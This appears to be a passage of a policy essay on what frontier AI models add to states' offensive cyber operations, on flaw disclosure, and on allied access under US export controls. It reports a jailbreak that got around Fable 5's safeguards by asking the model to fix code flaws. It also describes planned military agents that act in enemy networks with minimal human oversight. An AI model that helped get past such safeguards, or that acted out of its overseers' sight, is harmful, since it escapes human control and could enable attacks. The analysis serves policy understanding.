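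A state would also probably not leave the model to work alone. Its operators could choose the target, supply access and private tools, correct the model's mistakes and decide when to wait. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker. A model that solves Zero Energy might only save a strong team time, but it might let a weaker team enter networks that team could not otherwise reach.

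## What do these models add to a state's offensive cyber operations?

The best-known reports of a government hacking with a frontier model concern Anthropic's Mythos and the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, was trying to cut Anthropic off. One source said the model was also being used more widely within the department. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it. Other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for weaknesses, and the NSA may have done the same.

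In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to The Decoder's account of the story, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, writes that two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Their judgement about what the model could do isn't evidence that anyone has used it in those countries' networks.

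Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). It is unclear whether the agency has used Mythos in a live operation, and whether the engineers take part in operations or only customise and set up the model. Several outlets wrote that the NSA was already using Mythos offensively, but Curry's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) reported that the agency first ran the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and had only begun to explore offensive uses. All these accounts of offensive use come from the same Financial Times article, so they don't corroborate one another.

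Curry also reports that the engineers help build custom applications. If that means a harness connecting Mythos to the agency's own tools and data, the engineers may be adding a good deal of capability, since both AISI and Booz Allen found that the same model performs better with a better harness. But a custom application could equally be a search tool for analysts.

### Flaws in classified systems

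TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* quotes Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. No government agency has publicly confirmed the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

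Less than two weeks later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that the agencies were probing their own defences, and that nobody has claimed an outsider got in.

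Warner was repeating a conversation, and "broke into" may have been shorthand for finding a way in. The official may have wanted to calm people down. Both accounts support the claim that Mythos quickly found flaws in systems the government protects carefully, but only Warner's supports the claim that it broke into them.

Many flaws in a system are useless to a spy, because an outsider can't reach them or because they give an intruder too few privileges to do anything. An agency testing its own network can give the model access and documentation, doesn't need to avoid detection, and can stop once it has a list of flaws. An intelligence service that wants documents from a foreign ministry has to get in without that help, stay hidden, find and extract the right files, and work out what they mean.

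Turning a flaw into an exploit has become much faster, at least for published flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether Mythos could turn public patches (the vendors' corrections) into working exploits. For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the model crashed the machine in 18 cases and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a patch strongly hints at where the flaw is. The result still matters for espionage because states often use flaws that the vendor has already corrected.

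### What a state needs

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote *No Shortcuts* (2022) to explain why so many governments had founded military cyber commands while relatively few carried out operations. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) sorts what a state needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure (PETIO). He considers people the most important, and in the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* he called exploits perhaps the least important.

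The models' most publicised skill therefore falls in the category Smeets ranks last. He developed the ranking before any model could find flaws on this scale, and models have since begun to do some of the work he assigns to people. But the framework still helps separate what a permissive model supplies from what the state has to find elsewhere.

**People.** A cyber force needs staff who find flaws, write tools and run operations. Smeets also lists linguists, country experts, strategists, lawyers and "targeteers", who nominate targets and estimate the harm to bystanders.

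The best on-the-record evidence that models can do some of these jobs comes from US Army Cyber Command. Since April 2026 it has been building AI agents for roles such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and it uses them in missions that include attacking networks (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). But the published accounts of his speech don't identify the task, the model or how many mistakes the agent made, and analytical support is not the same as attacking a network. Humans still check all the agents' work.

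Much of this assistance doesn't require a permissive model, since an ordinary one will translate an email or sort a spreadsheet. A lower refusal rate matters more when the material is classified, as with Claude Gov, or when the job is to develop an exploit. A model can also translate the material an operation brings back and pick out names. Someone who knows the country and is accountable for the judgement still has to decide whether a document is genuine, or whether it should change a government's policy.

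Some operations depend on people with physical access to the target, and relaxing a model's refusals does not provide that access. In the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian nuclear centrifuges, which researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic gathered intelligence inside the facility that the planners used to update and install the malware.

A permissive model probably adds most to exploit development, because ordinary versions refuse requests for exploits. The most prized exploits use zero-days, flaws unknown to the vendor, but Rob Joyce, when he led the NSA's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without them. Smeets says that most military operations use known flaws. An attacker using a known flaw has to act before the target installs the patch, so if a model can help build an exploit in hours,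 a state could get into systems that would have been patched by the time a human team finished.

Joyce also stressed that attackers need to know the target's network better than its owner does. A model can work through network records faster than a person can, but the agency has to supply them. An agency that has watched a target for years has these records, while a new service may have little more than an address.

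**Toolset.** A model can write software to collect files or keep access to a target's systems, and adapt it if those systems differ from what the planners expected. Testing the software is harder. Smeets cites the security expert Dan Geer, who argues that knowing what conditions a tool will encounter, and how to handle them, is harder than finding a flaw. Stuxnet's planners built a replica of the Iranian plant with centrifuges from Libya to test their code repeatedly before the attack. A model might have written the code sooner, but the planners would still have needed centrifuges and engineers.

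An operation needs more testing when the state wants a more specific result. Smeets compares this with theft from a car. Anyone with a hammer can smash a window on a quiet street and take a handbag, but taking a particular bag from a particular moving car at 2 pm requires planning, surveillance and a way to be sure it works. According to a review of *No Shortcuts* at American University, states with strong legal and political constraints tend to choose targeted operations, which need custom tools and care to avoid harming bystanders. A cheap exploit may therefore add less for the United States and its allies than for a state that doesn't mind whom it hits.

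**Infrastructure.** An operation needs servers, internet domains and accounts that don't lead back to the attacker. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. A state also needs practice ranges and databases of possible targets. Smeets estimates that many European ranges cost a few million, while the US Army is investing about a billion in one. A model can help run this infrastructure, but the state still needs the money to build it and years of collected data to fill the databases.

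Models also create a new infrastructure problem. An agency can protect its secrets by running a model on a classified network, but that network is cut off from the internet, where most targets are. Someone then has to move the model's output to the systems that connect to the target. Using a developer's cloud instead avoids this step but creates records outside the agency.

Army Cyber Command has been seeking AI agents for mainly offensive missions, according to contracting documents described in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The agents would act inside an opponent's network with minimal human oversight and report back as little as possible. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. The largest models run in data centres, so an agent that rarely contacts its operators would probably have to use a smaller,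 less capable model. The best test scores may therefore be a poor guide to what such an agent could do.

An agency's structure affects how quickly a new tool reaches the person who needs it. In July 2026 the NSA restored its hacking unit as a standalone office under its old name, Tailored Access Operations. According to *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026), a former employee complained that a 2016 reorganisation had split developers from operators just when the agency had been moving them closer together. A model that writes code might make that kind of separation less of a problem, because an operator could change a tool without waiting for another office.

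A model could draft a request for legal authority to carry out an operation, but it can't grant that authority. A contract that allows offensive use of the model doesn't authorise any particular operation either. When US Cyber Command planned its 2016 operation against the Islamic State's use of the internet, lawyers helped write the authorisation process and the plan for notifying others. According to Smeets, an operation like Stuxnet needed the president's approval until 2018.

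In some countries the law also limits how much practice cyber commands get. Smeets notes that the German and Dutch commands need a parliamentary mandate and can't operate in peacetime, which makes it hard to recruit, train and keep good people. The Dutch command had never deployed independently at the time of his interview. A more capable model would give its staff a better tool but no more experience of real networks.

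The US government is paying to make these models part of its operations. Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget documents cited in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The effort's stated purpose is to help operators process large volumes of data, identify malicious activity and respond faster. This suggests that the command expects benefits well beyond exploits, and many of those benefits may be defensive.

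### A 100-day operation

If a model speeds up only the research, the whole operation speeds up by less. Suppose, as an invented example, that a mature cyber service needs 100 days for an operation. It spends 40 days finding flaws and building tools, and 60 studying the target, getting approval, setting up servers, moving quietly through the network and reading the stolen data. If a model makes the 40-day part ten times faster, that part takes 4 days and the whole operation takes 64, which makes it about 1.6 times faster.

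More generally, if a model speeds up the 40-day part by a factor of *s*, the whole operation runs 100 / (60 + 40/*s*) times as fast. The other 60 days limit the overall speedup to a factor of about 1.7, however good the model becomes at research.

| Assumption | Research and tools | Everything else | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 days | 60 days | 100 days | – |
| Research ten times faster | 4 days | 60 days | 64 days | 1.6 times |
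| Research takes no time | 0 days | 60 days | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| Research ten times faster, everything else twice as fast | 4 days | 30 days | 34 days | 2.9 times |

Once research is down to 4 days, halving the other 60 days would save 30 more, while making research instant would save only 4. Models may be able to halve the time for some of that other work, since the newest ones can cross a simulated company network unaided and the Army's agents already do analysis. But part of the 60 days is spent waiting, for example for a minister's signature or for the right official to log in. Moving slowly may also keep an intruder hidden, so a service that rushes could lose its access.

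Faster research can increase the number of operations a service runs each year by more than it speeds up each operation. Suppose the service has one research team, which can prepare about nine operations a year, and three operating teams, which together can run 18 because each needs 60 days per operation. If a model makes research ten times faster, the service can run all 18. Its output doubles, although each operation is only 1.6 times faster. The research team could now prepare about 91 operations a year, but to run that many, the service would have to hire many more operators or give their work to models too.

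### A service that could not start

A small service may have nobody who can do the 40-day part. The model can let it run operations it couldn't run before, and a ratio of speeds doesn't capture that.

Suppose the small service also takes longer to do the rest of the work, 120 days. With the model, its operation takes 124 days, longer than the mature service needed without one. But without the model, the small service could not have run the operation at all. If it gets the rest of the work right 30% of the time, its chance of success rises from zero to at most 30%. A mature service that succeeds 80% of the time may stay at 80% and just finish sooner.

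A model adds less to a small service's capability if the service already had a good alternative. Smeets mentions that states buy capabilities from private companies. A service with money and a willing supplier may already be able to start offensive operations, in which case a model mainly makes them cheaper and the service less dependent on the seller. Help from allies is a weaker alternative than it might appear. In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets argues that new cyber commands will have to rely on themselves and not expect much from allies.

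The small service is also less able to check the model's work. Inexperienced operators might not realise until afterwards that an exploit was likely to crash the target and alert its owner, and they are less likely to notice when an agent has gone beyond its permitted targets. A permissive model might therefore lead to more failed or damaging operations by a small service, as well as more successful ones.

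A state using these models would probably have the most success against modest targets, such as a poorly maintained company whose network resembles those in public tests. Sabotaging a specific power station on a chosen date would still require engineers, a test environment and detailed knowledge of that station. Smeets notes that Russia's hackers have had years of practice on Ukrainian power grids and have still sometimes failed.

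### Why the uplift could be large

Skilled hackers are scarce, so an agency has to choose its targets carefully. It may spend months on a foreign defence ministry and ignore the ministry's smaller suppliers, even though a supplier might hold the same plans. If copies of a model can do most of the work for a few hundred dollars each, the agency can try all the suppliers at once. The model can be less skilled than the agency's best hackers and still be good enough for the targets they don't have time for.

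Booz Allen claims that AI can already carry out much of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only for critical decisions. The firm has a commercial interest in saying so, but the range results are consistent with its claim for networks without active defenders. Just Security argues that fully autonomous operations would be extraordinarily valuable to states. It thinks that building systems to run them is technically feasible before the end of the decade, but it acknowledges the limits of extrapolating from current trends.

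In June 2026 the signals intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement that frontier models would transform both offence and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to The Decoder. The agencies know more than outsiders about what the models can do in practice. But they were urging business leaders to improve their defences, which gave them a reason to stress urgency, and they didn't publish their evidence.

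Running many operations at once creates work and risks beyond the price of running the model. Someone has to choose each target, obtain authority and make sure that operations don't interfere with each other. Copies of one model may also behave similarly, so defenders who learn to recognise one intrusion could find the others. Each extra intrusion also produces more material to read. Models can help read it, but an agency that already collects more than it uses may gain little from collecting ten times as much.

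More operations also don't necessarily mean more influence. Smeets gives the example of an attack that wipes an Iranian oil company's data without changing Iran's foreign policy. Even people with full access to the secret record disagree about what past operations achieved. Ash Carter, a former defense secretary, thought the cyber operations against the Islamic State were often not very effective, while some generals considered them important in disrupting the group's propaganda. This disagreement suggests it will be hard to measure what a model adds beyond the speed and number of operations.

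### Why it could be small

Mature agencies were breaking into well-defended networks long before these models existed. The NSA's hacking unit has roots in the early 1990s, and Stuxnet is nearly two decades old. The United States then prepared, but never carried out, a much broader plan called Nitro Zeus to damage Iran's critical infrastructure if nuclear negotiations failed. If a state refrains from operations because they are illegal or might start a war, better exploits won't change its decision.

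This argument is persuasive for a few very important operations, on which a government will spend whatever it takes, but less so for the rest. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated that the US government kept "probably dozens" of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016. An agency with dozens has reason to save them for targets that justify the risk of losing one. If a model can replace a lost exploit within days, the agency can risk using one against a minor target.

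Targets can also use AI to defend themselves. WinBuzzer reports that partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws, any of which a spy might have used. Countries outside the programme can turn to freely available open-weight models, which Uren (2026) argues have closed the gap with the frontier, making the debate over access to Mythos moot. But Semafor put the top open-source models less than a year behind, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate of seven months for Chinese models. On either estimate, exclusive access gives a state a short lead that it has to keep renewing.

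But a defender benefits from finding a flaw only after someone has written a patch and installed it. According to Smeets, vendors take an average of 150 days to patch flaws in industrial control systems, and owners may then take a long time to install the update. IAPS argues that defenders can't keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends public money and technical help for patching, which suggests that defenders lack more than access to a good model.

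Patching also doesn't stop every kind of attack. An expert interviewed by Defense One (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 could find and fix software flaws but missed lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one machine to others. He was developing a product to detect such attacks, and stronger models have appeared since. But his distinction still holds, because an intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

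For a mature service, the evidence is consistent with a moderate gain on each important operation and a potentially large increase in the number of ordinary operations. How long that increase lasts depends on how fast targets adapt and whether the supplier keeps providing the model. An agency that reorganises its work around one company's model can lose the benefit at short notice, as parts of the NSA found when they lost access to Mythos 5.

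### Keep the flaw or report it?

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software must either keep it secret or tell the vendor. Keeping it secret lets the agency use it against foreign targets but leaves the country's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. If the agency tells the vendor, everyone can install the patch, including the targets. The choice is hardest for the most powerful flaws because they give access to the most systems, both foreign and domestic. In the United States, agencies weigh such cases in an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

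The NSA's reported use of Mythos on Microsoft's systems raises this problem, since American agencies and foreign governments both run Microsoft software. The public accounts don't cover what the agency did with any flaws it found.

The danger of keeping a software flaw secret became obvious in 2017, when hacking tools that had leaked from US intelligence, including an exploit called EternalBlue, helped two attacks spread around the world. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, which disrupted the British health service, and Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage. Smeets thinks neither attack would have spread so far without the leak.

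Frontier models make it less valuable to keep a flaw secret because they make it more likely that someone else will find it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that others have a 10% chance of finding a flaw each year. The chance that it's still secret after two years is 81%. If better models raise the chance of discovery to 10% each month, that figure falls to about 8%. An agency that finds a flaw with Mythos has particular reason to worry, because about 150 other organisations have used the same model to look for flaws. However, models might find so many different flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for Mythos.

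An agency also gives up less by reporting a flaw if models let it find a replacement in a few days, rather than after months of expert work. Both effects favour reporting more flaws, at least in software that the agency's own country depends on. The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger when the product is common in the target country and rare at home.

If these models found thousands of flaws a year, officials would struggle to review them with a process built for dozens, and vendors might not be able to patch them all at once. Officials might then set a general rule, such as reporting every flaw in common American products, or have a model sort the cases and review only the most serious themselves. An agency could also keep a flaw secret simply because nobody had reviewed it yet.

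An agency can still use a flaw after reporting it to the vendor. Once the vendor publishes a patch, Mythos may be able to produce an exploit within hours, while some owners take months to install the patch. Reporting the flaw could therefore protect domestic networks that update quickly, while still letting the agency attack foreign targets that don't. Criminals and rival states with similar models could also attack organisations in the agency's own country that are slow to update.

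## Which allied governments get access, and on whose terms?

A US ally that wants the best American models for its cyber agencies needs the developer to agree and the US government not to object. In June 2026 the US government objected to foreign use of Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Access has since returned unevenly. Nearly all the uses that developers have announced for allied governments are defensive.

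### Project Glasswing abroad

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 2 June it announced access for about 150 more in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each newcomer had to meet the company's security requirements before using the model. Many run power, water, health or communications services, and others maintain software that governments and companies worldwide depend on. They use Mythos to look for flaws in their own code.

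Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a partial list of countries that the Financial Times got from one unnamed person. The list includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries, but not the United Kingdom or Israel. Their absence is weak evidence that British and Israeli organisations did not get access, because the list has only 14 countries and covers only the June expansion.

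The list also doesn't show which governments have the model. If a Japanese power company scans its own software with Mythos, Japan's intelligence services gain nothing directly. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an entry on a news aggregator, cites unnamed sources about a plan to give Mythos to the Five Eyes and NATO, but Anthropic's announcement mentions neither.

Access to any version of Mythos is documented for only a few government bodies. In the United States, they include the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got the model around 10 June but had no clear guidance from the White House on it. Abroad, Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing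 Mythos 5 in September.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. It had 90 minutes to act, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*.

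Earlier administrations had restricted exports of chips and supercomputers, but none had gone this far with an AI model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak.

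David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side, saying that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one unnamed source for another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Neither motive had much to do with allies. A jailbreak works just as well for an American user, and a Chinese intrusion is a reason to improve security at the breached organisation. But export law restricts people by nationality, so the order applied to British and Australian officials as well as other foreign nationals.

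*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that the US spy agency had also lost some of its access. The order applied only to foreigners, so the most likely explanation is Anthropic's decision to turn the model off for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, which is why CISA could still have it in mid-June. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing probably kept the older model too, since Anthropic said that access to its other models would not change.

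On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order by naming trusted entities to which Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence. The list has more than 100 American companies and institutions, including many of the largest firms, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick's letter also covered those entities' foreign employees. A British engineer at an American bank on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a British government agency apparently still could not.

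By early July the US government had lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had added a classifier to block most uses of Amazon's technique. It had also agreed to give the government more early access to models that could affect national security and to share what it learned about jailbreaks and misuse. Anthropic was still trying to widen access to Mythos 5 and hoped to include foreign users, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

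The public version therefore returned before foreign organisations could count on the permissive one. That may explain why reports differ on how long the ban lasted. ITPro reported three weeks, but Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* says the order shut out Australian security agencies and that the administration partly relaxed it after "a couple of months".

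### How a model is exported without leaving the country

Export controls were designed for things that cross a border, such as machines, software and technical documents. Mythos 5 ran on servers in the United States, and its weights never left the country. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains how the government could still treat access to the model as an export.

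If Anthropic copied the weights to a computer in London, that would be an ordinary export. If an official in London sends a question to a server in Virginia, only text crosses the Atlantic, but the official can still use the model's abilities. If a French engineer uses the model at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, nothing crosses a border. US law has a category for this last case, the "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as sending it abroad.

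The deemed export rule was written to cover the sharing of technical knowledge, such as showing a foreign colleague how to make a controlled part. Someone who uses a model gets its answers but learns little about how to build one. Reddie says it is debatable whether existing law clearly covers such use. Lutnick's letter expressly waived the licence for deemed exports of Mythos 5, which presupposes that the law does cover it. Anthropic complied and the government then backed down, so the episode did not settle the legal question.

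How easily the US government can cut off an ally's access depends on where the model runs. If it runs on American servers, a letter to the developer is enough. A copy on the ally's own classified network would keep running after such an order, as Claude Gov would in the Pentagon, though the developer would have to stop supplying updates and engineers. But moving the weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, so the ally would need American permission first.

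Published open-weight models have so far escaped these controls, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Testing a model and using it

AISI uses its access to American models to test them, often before release, and publishes many of its results. British intelligence agencies can learn from these tests, since the National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and helped review the Zero Energy range. To use a model for offensive operations, however, an intelligence service would need access for months, a connection to secret tools and data, and terms that permit intrusion.

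Even access for testing is voluntary. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. According to the same report, also covered in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, British officials feared a wider "protectionist" trend among American developers.

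This may have been a one-off decision, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier and went on to test GPT-6.2 Astra. But if the officials are right, Britain would lose its early warning of what new models can do. The loss would matter most when a model was new and few defenders had prepared for it.

ENISA had to negotiate for months before it could begin testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

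### OpenAI's access for Europe and NATO

OpenAI has been more open about its allied customers. On 17 November 2026 it described work with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's networks, and with several European bodies through Daybreak.

| Body | Stated use | Results that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's NCIA | Protecting allied networks | Up to 300 billion tokens a month; no findings given |
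| ENISA | Finding flaws in software that EU institutions use | Four vulnerabilities, all since fixed |
| Poland's cyber agency | Finding flaws in network equipment and other defensive work | Six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers |
| The French and German cyber agencies | Cyber defence | None given |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Defending civilian infrastructure | None given |

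None of these bodies is a foreign intelligence service. The Polish case shows the defensive benefit most clearly. Researchers directed the models and tested the findings on real routers, and MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks that the Polish team had already seen. ENISA and the EU's emergency response team separately used models from several developers to review 27 software projects, and the maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The reviewers examined source code rather than running applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), so the figure gives little idea of how well the models would do against a live system.

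NATO's 300 billion tokens would cover 3,000 attempts at The Last Ones, at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. But reading a large codebase also uses tokens quickly, so we can't tell from the total what NATO used them for.

It is also unclear how permissive NATO's models are. The headline of Tucker (2026), *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, points to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's top specialist model. But OpenAI wrote only of "advanced cybersecurity models" and did not say which of Daybreak's two tiers the agency is in. The lower tier would leave most of a model's trained refusals in place.

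### What Crossed Swords trains

OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. In a new part of the training, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for "cyber operations" with Daybreak. OpenAI stressed human oversight and described the exercise as part of its work with defenders.

Crossed Swords has trained attackers for years. In 2020 the centre's head of exercises called it "an exercise focusing on offensive cyber operations", in NATO CCDCOE's *Cyber defence training continues as exercise Crossed Swords is executed remotely*. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which leads the alliance's training and innovation, described the 2023 edition as preparation for "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations". Crossed Swords also trains the people who play the enemy in Locked Shields, NATO's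 main cyber defence exercise.

The 2025 edition was broader. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) lists about 240 participants from 40 nations, two cyber headquarters, offensive cyber units and teams that hunted for intruders. The National Guard, which sent members from Maryland, says the exercise develops both offensive and defensive capabilities.

In 2025 the exercise's organisers ran freely available models on their own small server. Participants planned first without AI and then with it. With AI, they obtained in seconds material that would have taken hours to compile, but they needed expertise to spot errors and gaps. By 2026 they were building agents on a leading American developer's service.

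The participants learned some skills that would help in a real intrusion, such as how to connect an agent to tools and notice when it goes wrong. The announcement does not specify how they used their agents, so they may have used them mainly for defence. Even an attack would probably have satisfied Daybreak's rule that the work be authorised, since the organisers control the simulated network. A developer can therefore forbid unauthorised intrusion and still help train the soldiers who will carry it out for their governments.

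This practice should help most the cyber commands that rarely get to operate, such as the German and Dutch ones, but a five-day exercise can replace only a little of the experience gained on foreign networks.

Allied operators can also learn alongside American ones. At this year's Cyber Flag exercise, which US Cyber Command began on 13 July, operators used real offensive and defensive tools on fictional networks, and the organisers made more use of AI. Officials from the Five Eyes and many other countries attended the linked symposium.

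### For and against sharing

The US and its allies run much of the same software, so when a Polish team gets a router flaw fixed, American owners who install the update get the fix too. Allies can also share the work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. If so, excluding it weakens the testing of American models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues that the United States relies on its Five Eyes partners and should not have withheld Mythos from them. She wants a common set of Western software tools.

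The Five Eyes cyber security agencies have not publicly settled who should get which model. On 22 June, while the order was in force, their heads published a joint warning about frontier AI. A senior NSA official signed it with his counterparts from the other four countries, whose citizens Washington had just barred from Mythos 5. They praised how openly they share threat information but did not mention access to the models. Their advice to organisations was to patch faster, replace old systems and use AI for defence.

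Leaks are the most obvious reason for caution. Each additional organisation with a permissive model is another place where an intruder could gain access to it, and unauthorised users have already gained access to Mythos through a contractor. But this is a stronger argument against giving access to many companies than against giving it to a few allied agencies. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. Adding five allied agencies to the 200 would raise it only to about 64%. The agencies would add more risk than this if they had fewer safeguards on their models or attracted more determined spies.

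An ally's aims may also differ from Washington's. The ally could use the model to spy on a country that Washington is negotiating with, or to look for secrets held by American companies. It could also find a flaw in American software and keep it for its own operations. If the model ran on the ally's own network, American agencies would have little chance of noticing such uses. The agencies could limit the risk by keeping the model and sharing only the flaws it finds, but then the ally would depend on what they chose to share.

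Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, it might see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors says his country wants to be first in line for the best models but understands why the US is careful about who gets them.

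The case for withholding the model from allies depends largely on how long the American lead lasts. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. While the ban was still in force, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology launched a platform that one security executive compared to Mythos, although an executive's comparison is weaker evidence than a test. If rivals are that close, the ban delays allies' defences for months and protects a lead that will soon end. If the lead is longer, withholding the model gives the United States an advantage that justifies some complaints from allies.

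The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the policy failed because encryption software became freely available around the world (Solicitors Journal, 2026). Today's best closed models are easier to restrict, because developers keep them on their own servers and running them takes a data centre. A hostile state could afford a data centre, so keeping the models from the most dangerous adversaries depends mainly on keeping the weights secret.

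### Planning around an American licence

After the June order, Aidan Gomez said it was "a massive wake-up call" for "anyone who was naive and perhaps hoping that this leverage wouldn't be exerted". Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian AI company that stands to gain if governments look for alternatives to American suppliers. But an executive at the software company Black Duck told ITPro that security managers had also become wary of AI services that a supplier can withdraw from the world market.

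A contract gives a customer limited protection. Many suppliers' standard terms let them suspend the service when the law requires it, and often treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control. The customer may have to keep paying during the suspension. Solicitors Journal suggests that large customers negotiate for notice, lower fees or a right to end the contract, but no contract can oblige a company to break an export order. Its more useful advice is to avoid building an essential process around one model.

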